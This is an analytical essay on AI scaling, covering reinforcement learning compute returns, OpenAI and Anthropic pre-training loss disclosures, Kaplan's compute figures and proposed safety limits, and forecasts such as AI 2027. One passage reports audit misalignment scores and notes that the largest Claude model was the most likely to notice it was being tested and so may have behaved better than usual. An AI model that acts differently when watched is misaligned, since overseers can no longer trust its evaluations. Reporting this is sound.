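| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

A chart from xAI's Grok 4 launch in July 2025 suggested that the company had already reached the third row. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. For a company at that point, the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten.

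He concluded that labs would have to rely mainly on letting models think for longer, and that this is less economical because a company pays for training once but for thinking every time someone uses the model. In one of his examples, most of the benefit of a reasoning model came from chains of thought about 30 times as long as before.

### What Sutskever and Amodei added

In a November 2025 interview with Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*), Sutskever said that companies were now using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, but added that this was "based on what people say on Twitter". Grok 4 made the rumour believable for xAI, but his remark shouldn't count as independent evidence about the other labs.

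He explained more about why the training uses so much compute. In its simple form, a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions before its answer gets a score, and it learns nothing until then. That one score then becomes the feedback for every action, including the bad steps in a successful attempt. He said this was "ostensibly" how OpenAI trained o1 and DeepSeek trained R1. He was OpenAI's chief scientist during much of the work on reasoning, so he may have known more than "ostensibly" implies.

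Sutskever expected labs to improve on this with value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is going. A chess player who loses a piece knows something has gone wrong before the game ends. Similarly, a model that abandons a line of proof after a thousand steps could immediately learn not to pursue it next time. Patel objected that the R1 paper had described this as difficult, because a model often has a wrong idea and later corrects it. Sutskever called the objection a "lack of faith in deep learning". But he also said a value function would only speed up learning, since a model could eventually learn the same things without one.

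Amodei made the broadest claim about scaling, in an interview that Fortune (2026) dates to 13 February 2026. He told Patel in *Dario Amodei* that other companies had published log-linear results for maths contests, meaning that scores rise by about the same amount each time training is multiplied by the same factor. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

Patel had just said that no scaling law for reinforcement learning was publicly known. Khatri and colleagues had published one four months earlier, but for much smaller models than Anthropic's, so Amodei's statement about a frontier lab was still new. He showed no curve and didn't say which tasks he meant.

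His claim is also compatible with Ord's. Ord agrees that scores rise log-linearly over the range that labs have tested, but argues that they rise too slowly to justify scaling much further. To answer him, Amodei would have had to say how much a tenfold increase raises scores. The ceilings that Khatri and colleagues found don't refute Amodei either, because each applies to one model with fixed training data, and a lab can start from a better base model or add new tasks.

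Labs put much of their effort into those tasks, which they call environments. An environment is a setting where a model can act and receive a reward, such as a simulated office program. Sutskever had heard that every company had a team producing them. He suspected that researchers often took inspiration from the tests they wanted their next model to do well on, which would make test scores rise faster than the model's usefulness.

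Amodei expected reinforcement learning to generalise better as it spread from maths contests to code and then to many other tasks, so Anthropic wasn't trying to teach every skill separately. He compared this to GPT-2, which learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better than GPT-1, which had learned from a narrow collection of text and generalised badly. Labs had evidently created a market for such tasks and environments, since Labelbox, which sponsored the episode, sells them.

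### The reply to Ord

Epoch AI published its reply to Ord three days after the date Fortune gives for the interview. Epoch agreed that when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, extra thinking is often a more efficient use of compute than more reinforcement learning. But it thought Ord had overstated how long the extra cost would last.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score that December. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only by a factor of about three in eight months, or about five at an annual rate. Epoch AI roughly estimated that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, though it warned that small distilled models may do better on benchmarks than in real use.

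A lab can also use successful long chains of thought to train a cheaper model, and the savings can later make up for the cost of generating them. The first users of a new ability still have to pay the full price.

Epoch AI also objected that the slope can change. The method Khatri and colleagues recommend improved more than twice as steeply with compute as the one DeepSeek used, though in much smaller runs than those behind o1 and o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient when it was such a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI thought better methods and more varied environments had probably improved the returns since then.

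Ord's largest numbers are very sensitive to the slope. If it doubled, a gain that had required 10,000 times as much compute would require only 100 times as much, and his figure of a million would fall to a thousand. A thousandfold increase in reinforcement learning compute would still be very expensive for a lab that already uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, because it would multiply the lab's total training compute by about 500.

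## What did researchers say about the limits of pre-training, and were they right?

As labs moved compute to reinforcement learning, many people concluded that pre-training had reached its limits. The argument centred on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as its largest model yet. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025) on the *Big Technology* podcast that the model was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm" and marked the next order of magnitude.

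Others were less impressed. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had deleted a line from its technical paper describing GPT-4.5 as "not a frontier model". Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025) listed pre-training's problems as "enormous costs, dwindling availability of good data and diminishing returns". In *GPT 4.5*, the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws".

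Reactions like these conflated three claims: that loss stops falling however much compute a lab adds, that labs run out of good text, and that money is better spent elsewhere, such as on reinforcement learning. Only the first would contradict a scaling law. A lab could run short of text, or stop building bigger base models to spend the money elsewhere, even if more compute would still lower loss.

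### What the researchers said

In April 2025, OpenAI released a recorded conversation between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and three people who built GPT-4.5. Alex Paino led the machine-learning side of pre-training, Amin Tootoonchian was the chief system architect, and Daniel Selsam worked on data efficiency and algorithms. They said the loss had fallen about as predicted and that the lower loss had again made the model more intelligent.

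Selsam thought data was the limit. Compute was growing much faster than the supply of text, so he thought labs would need new algorithms that could learn more from the same text. He guessed that the best algorithms need 100,000 to a million times more data than people do. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* also describes learning more from limited new data as the team's route to further progress.

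The Chinchilla rule shows why text becomes scarce before chips do. If model size and data should grow equally, 100 times as much compute requires 10 times as much text. A company can keep buying chips, but it can't buy ten times as much text as the internet holds. The model had just been poorly received, so the team had an obvious reason to say that training had gone well. It had less reason to volunteer that data was becoming the limit, so that remark is more credible.

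Sutskever went further when he talked to Patel in November 2025. He divided recent history into an age of research, from roughly 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from roughly 2020 to 2025, when companies had a recipe that reliably turned more compute and data into better models. They liked it because it was a low-risk way to spend money, whereas research might produce nothing. But data is finite, he said, and he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. So it was "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He also thought models generalised far worse than people do, a problem that more of the same training might not fix. His own start-up had much less compute than the largest labs, so he stood to gain if investors came to believe that ideas mattered more than chips.

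Google's researchers sounded more optimistic that autumn. Sebastian Borgeaud, who led pre-training for Gemini 3 and had worked on Chinchilla, gave his first podcast interview to Matt Turck on *The MAD Podcast*. He said data had gone from effectively unlimited to limited, which made some older techniques for learning from small datasets interesting again. He still considered scale important but thought improvements in architecture and data might now matter more. According to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, he said, "We're not really building a model anymore," meaning that the team was building a whole system around the neural network.

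According to gdymind's notes from the Gemini 3 question session, the speaker was asked whether data was running out and replied, "I don't quite buy it", adding that Gemini had trained on only part of the available video. The team spent much of its time filtering data, partly because text written by weaker models had spread across the web and could make a new model worse.

The researchers disagreed about how serious the shortage of data was, but none of them said that loss had stopped falling.

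### Did loss stop falling?

Outsiders could not check this until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. The measure is log-perplexity. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, one takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms over all N tokens:

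loss = −(1/N) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN)

OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, because private code is unlikely to have leaked into the training data. The GPT-4.5 team had publicly mentioned the same test in 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI published the results.

The table combines figures from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token.

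| OpenAI model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as its team had said. People who saw the model as the end of scaling laws were wrong about the loss, though they may have been right that the improvement wasn't worth the price.

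Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for GPT-4.5. OpenAI plotted loss against time, but a scaling law relates loss to compute, so the apparent plateau doesn't show that scaling stopped working. During this period, OpenAI was also releasing cheaper models such as GPT-4o, which matched GPT-4's loss. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would show whether loss kept falling as compute increased.

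After February 2026, the pretraining loss of OpenAI's released models fell about seven times as fast as before, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) wrote for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until that month and about 0.156 a year afterwards.

Compute alone probably can't explain such a drop. If GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4, as Chen's remark suggests, that increase lowered the loss by 0.034. At the same rate, getting from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have taken about 2,400 times as much compute in 21 months. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that OpenAI found a better way to train, as Selsam had said labs would need to.

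Some of the drop could also come from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and OpenAI admitted that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubted Ord's explanation but pointed out that GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. OpenAI may also have put more code into its training data, which would make the model better at predicting OpenAI's codebase without necessarily making it better at everything else. Raschka mentions the amount of code in the mix as one of the dull choices that improve pre-training, and the Gemini speaker called pre-training a "zero-sum game" between types of data.

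Twelve days after OpenAI's post, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve. Anthropic uses different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225.

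That is good evidence that pre-training kept improving at a second company. It is weaker evidence that the improvement suddenly sped up, because the loss of Anthropic's released models fell less than twice as fast after February 2025 as before.

### Did the labs run out of good text?

The loss curves are weaker evidence about the supply of text, because a lab can lower its loss by finding more text, paying people to write it, generating it with a model or learning more from what it already has. OpenAI and Anthropic didn't say how much each of these contributed.

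The results rule out the idea that a shortage of text would stop pre-training from improving by 2026. They are consistent with what Selsam and Borgeaud had said, that labs would have to use limited data better, and both would presumably take the falling loss as a sign that labs had done so. The Gemini speaker's point about unused video doesn't refute them, because video may teach a model a lot about the physical world, but an hour of it doesn't replace an hour of reading about organic chemistry.

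Showing that text is scarce would require details about the training data, such as how often labs repeat the same documents and how much a model gains from each repetition. Labs disclose almost nothing about this, so the best evidence that data has become a constraint is still the researchers' statements, which at least agree across two rival companies.

### Did money buy more elsewhere?

To compare pre-training with other ways of spending money, one needs a measure of what the finished model can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method behind it, which models the score of model m on benchmark b as

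score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Fitting all the scores together lets Epoch compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch sets the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

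Kaplan's post uses Anthropic's internal version of the index. The figures below are again from 机器之心, and losses are comparable only within one company.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Anthropic's version of the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
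| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Claude, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o. The reasoning models o1 and o3 gained 15.5 and 22 points, while their pre-training loss stayed almost the same. By Ord's figures, o1's reinforcement learning used only about 1% as much compute as its pre-training, so in 2024 and early 2025 OpenAI got larger gains from reinforcement learning than from more pre-training, and for far less money.

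The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, so its score of 137 leaves out whatever that training would have added. When OpenAI released the model, it wrote that scaling pre-training and scaling reasoning would complement each other, because a model that knows more is a better foundation for reasoning.

Epoch AI's public index shows the same pattern over a longer period. Scores rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 152 for GPT-5.2, while OpenAI's pre-training loss barely moved. Epoch AI also found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of progress.

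Epoch AI's November 2026 newsletter reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 on the public index. That is 37 points above o1-mini's score in September 2024, or about 17 points a year, so the index shows no sign that AI progress as a whole stalled.

It is harder to say how much of the gain in 2026 came from pre-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR estimated the fall in OpenAI's loss had sped up by between four and ten times, but found no equivalent acceleration in capabilities. A model can become much more capable without a lower loss, and a faster fall in loss doesn't produce a proportional gain in capabilities.

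In November 2026, the blogger nostalgebraist noticed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of progress on the index had roughly doubled for OpenAI in 2024 and for Anthropic in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, which would explain why its progress sped up without a new breakthrough in pre-training. But Anthropic's loss was also falling by then, so the two causes are hard to separate.

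### Kaplan's disclosure about compute

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, and public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, disclosed the same information on social media that day.

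For scale, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take a little under four months to perform 10^26 operations if each managed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic had not left out a separate, larger amount of compute for that stage.

Kaplan thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its own research. This is consistent with earlier estimates. Epoch AI calculated that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a capability that took 3.6 × 10^27 operations to reach would take 10^26 two years later. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* also attributes perhaps 60% or 80% of AI progress to algorithms.

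Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This fits what Sholto Douglas told Patel in 2024. A lab with more chips can find better algorithms sooner, even if it never uses them all for one huge training run. But if algorithms were already the main source of progress in the early 2020s, research mattered a great deal during the age of scaling, which fits less well with Sutskever's dates. Sutskever could reply that he meant new ideas as big as pre-training, whereas labs had mostly been making an old method more efficient. On that reading, the falling losses of 2026 don't show whether he was right.

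Anthropic had a stake in this argument. Pachocki had proposed that labs agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, and stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He liked loss because it sums up broad ability in one number and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan wanted to keep loss as an early warning but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it.

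One objection to a cap on loss was that loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a cap could have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a passage in which Kaplan wrote that loss usually sets a minimum for what a model can do, but no maximum. He also thought labs could easily make their loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how they lower the learning rate at the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a lab would lose almost nothing by doing this.

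Kaplan also worried that a cap would push labs towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. He cited misalignment scores from automated audits of four Claude models that had gone through post-training together. Lower scores are better, and they fell with model size, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it otherwise would. Kaplan called the evidence preliminary, and four models from one company are too few to settle the question.

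Kaplan proposed limits based on several measures instead, including an index of finished capabilities, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wanted outside evaluators inside the labs. These proposals are reasonable, but they would also leave Anthropic free to keep improving its pre-training, which was going well.

机器之心 notes that 10^26 is also the threshold that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use to define frontier models, and that Anthropic had been asking since June 2026 to lower it to 10^25. The disclosure that most new Claude models fell below the existing threshold was a strong argument for lowering it. The lower threshold would also cover Anthropic's own models, so the company wasn't just trying to burden its rivals.

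The claim about operations is specific enough for an auditor or former employee to contradict, so Anthropic is unlikely to have invented it. The word "dominated" is vaguer, since Kaplan didn't say what share of the gains came from algorithms. Nobody can calculate that share without knowing how much compute each model used.

### What outsiders had inferred

For years, outsiders had estimated the size of closed models from prices, chip purchases and remarks in interviews. For example, Benjamin Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Mythos model cost about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times larger.

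Even if that is right, the training compute remains very uncertain. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters a model uses per token multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model five times larger would need 5 times as much compute to train on the same amount of text, and 25 times as much if the text grew in proportion. And Anthropic might have raised the price simply because customers would pay it.

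The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov had estimated from Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins that an earlier group of models, Opus 4.x, took 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he revised this estimate in a reply to backslashN. To make the numbers fit, he lowered his guess for the parameters used per token from about 650 billion to 450 billion and his guess for the number of chips from 50,000 to 25,000. He also changed his assumptions about the chips' number format, how efficiently they ran and how much text the model was trained on for its size.

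Nesov's original estimate was careful and explained its assumptions, but so many of them were uncertain that a quite different set fitted the same prices. An outsider learns little about whether such an estimate is right by checking it against another based on the same prices.

The error also affects estimates of algorithmic progress, which compare capabilities with training compute. If outsiders overestimated compute more for recent models than for older ones, they credited extra compute with progress that came from better algorithms, and Epoch AI's sixfold figure may be too low. Overestimating every model's compute by the same factor would not change the yearly rate of improvement.

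Kaplan was talking about "most" models and gave no figure for any particular one. Nesov thought Mythos and Fable might still have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable. He estimated that algorithms discovered since then made training about three times as efficient, so a new developer would need about 10^26 operations to match that version, and more to match Fable 5.2.

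## How did forecasters and safety researchers use the remarks?

Outsiders could estimate the size of a closed model from its price, but they couldn't use prices to estimate how much faster research would go with more chips or with AI researchers, so some forecasters turned to interviews. One based much of an argument on a single transcript. Others made arguments that resemble a podcast conversation without citing one, so it is hard to establish whether podcasts influenced them.

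### A growth forecast that leaned on one interview

In early 2025, Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* tried to connect the practical limits of running an AI lab with forecasts of economic growth. Many people at the labs expected AI to automate AI research, improve itself quickly and then automate the whole economy. Inference Magazine thought they were overlooking how short of compute the labs were. It quoted Sholto Douglas's guess about Gemini twice, and wrote that most of its analysis of automated AI research relied on his 2024 interview with Patel. It had found very little other public information about how such research works at frontier labs.

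Inference Magazine concluded from the guess that labs are held back by a shortage of compute for experiments, not of researchers. It argued that an AI that writes code as well as a research engineer but has worse ideas than a human scientist would add little, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Douglas had also told Patel that research was largely about working out why ideas fail, and was not "pumping out thousands and thousands and thousands of lines of code". Inference Magazine took this to mean that writing experiments is a small part of the job, so automating it would free up little time.

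Running an AI with research ideas of its own would also take up chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine guessed that labs use about 60% of their compute to serve customers, 20–30% to train the main models and 10% for experiments. Labs would then have no use for an AI whose ideas were 90% as good as the best human researcher's, since the human's experiments would be a better use of the chips. Even an AI with better ideas might not help much. Douglas had said that trends from small experiments don't always hold, and Inference Magazine doubted that more intelligence would greatly improve decisions about what goes into the largest runs.

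Several of these steps go well beyond the transcript. Douglas was guessing about one programme, but later in the essay his guess becomes a premise about research labs in general, "that 10 times more compute means 5 times more progress", though still with an "if" before it. Douglas gave no breakdown of how labs use their chips, and Inference Magazine called its own figures extremely rough. Douglas's remark about lines of code is also weak evidence about how researchers spend their time. The researchers Owen interviewed for Epoch AI said coding and debugging took much longer than coming up with hypotheses.

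Inference Magazine's second argument, which didn't depend on Douglas's remarks, was that a well-run lab should always be short of compute. Chips for experiments cost a lab billions of dollars, while a researcher costs a few million a year at most. If chips sit idle because nobody has enough ideas, the lab should hire more researchers.

This is sensible, but it only shows that a lab hires until another researcher is no longer worth the salary. If AI makes research labour much cheaper, the lab will want more of it. A commenter on the essay also pointed to a chart suggesting that OpenAI spent about as much on salaries as on compute for experiments, which would make researchers a major expense too.

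### What would change if Douglas was wrong?

Inference Magazine forecast that AI would add 3 to 9 percentage points to annual economic growth for 20 years, which it called "transformative, but not explosive". The figures came from a separate model of how many tasks AI can do, how easily those tasks can replace the ones it can't, and how much AI costs to run.

| Case | Tasks AI can do | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | Cost of AI per hour | Growth added per year over 20 years |
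|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most optimistic | 35% | 4 | $4 | 19.3 points |
| Realistic upper bound | 30% | 2 | $10 | 12.2 points |
| Lower bound | 20% | 0.5 | $40 | 3.5 points |

Inference Magazine then reduced these figures because spending tends to shift towards things that are hard to automate, such as healthcare and housing. It estimated that this shift had cut American growth by about a quarter in recent decades. Taking a quarter off the lower two results gives 2.6 and 9.2 points, close to the published range.

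The calculation doesn't use Douglas's guess, so doubling or halving the guess would leave the range unchanged. But the guess bears on whether the inputs would stay valid for 20 years. The model assumes that AI can do only tasks that people do on a laptop, and that AI costs roughly as much to run as OpenAI's o1 did. It also leaves out any increase in research output. If AI made AI research much faster, cheaper models and better robots could make these assumptions out of date within a few years. Inference Magazine itself cites a report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that gives a one-in-three chance of growth above 30% a year once AI can do every task.

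If ten times the compute would only double the speed of research, chips would be less of a limit than Inference Magazine thought, and a large AI workforce might achieve more. If Douglas's guess was too low, the case for slow progress would be stronger. But Inference Magazine needed to know what happens when a lab adds researchers, which even an exact figure for chips wouldn't show.

Inference Magazine acknowledged that progress could be much faster than it expected if AI systems doing research became far better than people at predicting the results of experiments, or if they were very cheap to run.

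### Quotations and private conversations in *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, came to a very different conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Automated researchers might then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He thanked Douglas and Patel, among others, for "formative discussions", and wrote that he had relied on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip".

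Aschenbrenner cited John Schulman's interview with Patel for the claim that better post-training had improved GPT-4 since its release. He used other evidence for the size of the improvement, including a rise from about 50% to 72% on a maths test. He counted the gain as "unhobbling", his term for removing obvious handicaps from a model that already has the underlying ability. If Schulman was wrong about the cause, the gain would belong in a different category, but the total progress would be about the same.

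A remark by Dario Amodei mattered more to Aschenbrenner's forecast, which assumed that a shortage of text wouldn't hold labs back. Meta had already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and a large crawl of the web contained only about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. Repeating the same text helps only up to a point. Aschenbrenner thought there was a real chance that progress would stall, but he quoted Amodei's reassurance on a podcast: "My guess is that this will not be a blocker".

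Aschenbrenner introduced this as something Amodei had said recently. In their 2026 interview, Patel told Amodei that they had last talked three years earlier, so the remark probably dates from 2023. Amodei also didn't describe a method in the remark. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the labs kept their results on this problem secret. His readers therefore had to trust Amodei's confidence without seeing the evidence for it.

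He added his own argument that a model should learn more from the same text if it studied more like a person. A person studying a maths textbook stops to think, discusses it with friends and tries the exercises, while a model in training only skims it. This argument makes a solution plausible but gives little indication of when labs would find one.

Aschenbrenner thought limited compute for experiments was probably the most important obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he didn't cite Douglas's estimate when he discussed it. He relied partly on private conversations. Colleagues at AI labs had agreed that avoiding bugs and unimportant experiments could easily save a factor of 3 to 10 in compute on most projects. An intern at a frontier lab had told him that a senior researcher could already predict the results of experiments the intern suggested.

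From this, Aschenbrenner concluded that automated researchers could use compute at least ten times as effectively, and that algorithms would therefore improve ten times as fast. But Douglas guessed that ten times the compute would make research only five times as fast. The extra labour from automated researchers might make up the difference, but Aschenbrenner would have to argue for that separately.

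It's unclear whether the podcast shaped this part of the essay. Patel brought up Alec Radford with Douglas while discussing how AI could speed up research, and less than three months later Aschenbrenner, discussing the same subject, asked readers to imagine "100 million automated Alec Radfords". But Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI, where Radford was famous, so he could have thought of him without the podcast. His thanks to Douglas and Patel show that he talked with them, but not which ideas he took from them.

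Aschenbrenner said the best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to progress at the frontier, and Bradbury thought this was because they lack compute. Aschenbrenner replied that most of them work on the wrong problems and don't know what the labs know. He also mentioned a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more compute for experiments than OpenAI, although it didn't seem to be improving its algorithms much faster.

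Inference Magazine later quoted the same rumour from Aschenbrenner to support nearly the opposite view, suggesting that if Gemini would gain so much from extra compute, labs with less compute might gain even more. Both readings are possible because the rumour includes no amounts and no information about how good each lab's researchers were.

### How a hypothetical became a budget

In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated how long labs could keep rapidly increasing the compute they spent on reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI had increased this compute tenfold from o1 to o3, in about four months. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10^23 operations, while the largest training runs used more than 10^26 in total. If reinforcement learning compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every four months, it would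 match the total for the largest runs in about nine months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, or about fourfold a year.

Epoch AI quoted no podcasts. Its closest source was a January 2025 essay in which Amodei wrote that spending "$1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains". Epoch AI wasn't sure whether these amounts described a particular model or were hypothetical.

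That month, Patel cited Amodei's essay less carefully. In his second interview with Douglas and Bricken, he recalled it as saying that Anthropic was "only spending $1 million on RL", and added "or something". Douglas explained why a lab might start small but didn't correct the figure. Anyone citing the transcript could mistake $1 million for Anthropic's confirmed budget. Amodei had written only that spending was small at every company and that $1 million was enough for large gains.

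Epoch AI also counted insiders' optimism as evidence. It noted that Amodei and researchers at OpenAI were confident about scaling reasoning models further, and because they had direct knowledge of the next models, it thought o3 was very likely not the limit. It didn't cite an interview for the OpenAI researchers' confidence. Insiders' confidence is reasonable evidence about the next model, which they may already have tested, but weaker evidence about models they hadn't yet started to train.

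### What the *AI 2027* authors asked researchers

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland asked researchers directly for roughly the same information that Inference Magazine had wanted from Douglas. They were working on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses the best people at every cognitive task by the end of 2027. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), they estimated that getting from an AI that matches the best human coder to such a superintelligence would take about a year, even with no increase in training compute.

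Between November 2024 and March 2025 they surveyed eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, more than the 4 times Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected. For research taste alone, excluding engineering, the median was 3.25 times.

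Forecasters and safety researchers also used two informal polls about compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make the respondent's research between 1.2 and 2 times faster. In a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median was 1.18 times. These six thought that with a tenth of their current compute they would still work at 60% of their current speed.

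These answers are far below Douglas's fivefold guess, probably in part because the respondents did safety research, which often needs fewer chips than work on new models does. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore lowered the 60% figure to 40% for researchers at the frontier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then imagined that everyone at a lab works 30 times faster with the same chips. Each researcher would have only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of work. They estimated that this would reduce the progress made in an hour of work to 22% of what it was before, so research as a whole would go about 7 times faster (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making every researcher as good as the best. Finally, they lowered the result to a speed-up of 26 because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots.

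The next table shows how much the result depends on the assumption about compute. The last row reverses Douglas's guess, so a tenth of the compute gives a fifth of the speed. The first and last rows assume a constant exponent and keep the other adjustments the same.

| Source of the assumption | Speed with a tenth of the compute | Speed-up when everyone works 30 times faster | Final speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
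| Slack poll, unadjusted | 60% | 14 times | 52 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | 40% | 7 times | 26 times |
| Douglas's guess | 20% | 2.8 times | 10 times |

Douglas's guess would cut Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate by more than half, but progress would still be fast under their forecast. They expected the next stage, from a superhuman AI researcher to one vastly better than any person, to take a median of 0.3 years. If all the speed-ups in that stage fell in the same proportion, it would take about 0.8 years.

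Kokotajlo and Lifland were somewhat reassured when another method gave almost the same answer. They started with the guesses of the five lab researchers whom Forethought had interviewed, which averaged about 5 times. They doubled this because the question had covered all AI progress, about half of which comes from training compute, then multiplied by 2.5 for the quality of the researchers, which gave 24. But the agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends, and both depend on adjustments that Kokotajlo and Lifland chose. They had also tried multiplying a list of separate gains, but rejected the result, 417, because it felt too high.

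This forecast differs from Inference Magazine's mostly for reasons other than the effect of compute. Inference Magazine expected AI researchers to use up chips that experiments needed, while Kokotajlo and Lifland thought a leading company could run 200,000 AI copies in 2027 on 5% of its compute. They also disagreed about talent. Inference Magazine suspected that the best people were already close to the limit of how well large experiments can be chosen. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought AI could become at least a thousand times better than the best people at selecting experiments. Douglas's interview can't resolve either disagreement.

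The surveys at least covered the questions the forecast depended on, and combined several people's answers. But the respondents were few and mostly anonymous, and readers can't look up their reasoning as they can Douglas's. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgement, and published a revamped model. By November 2026 their organisation, the AI Futures Project, was relying mainly on an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up one lab's research.

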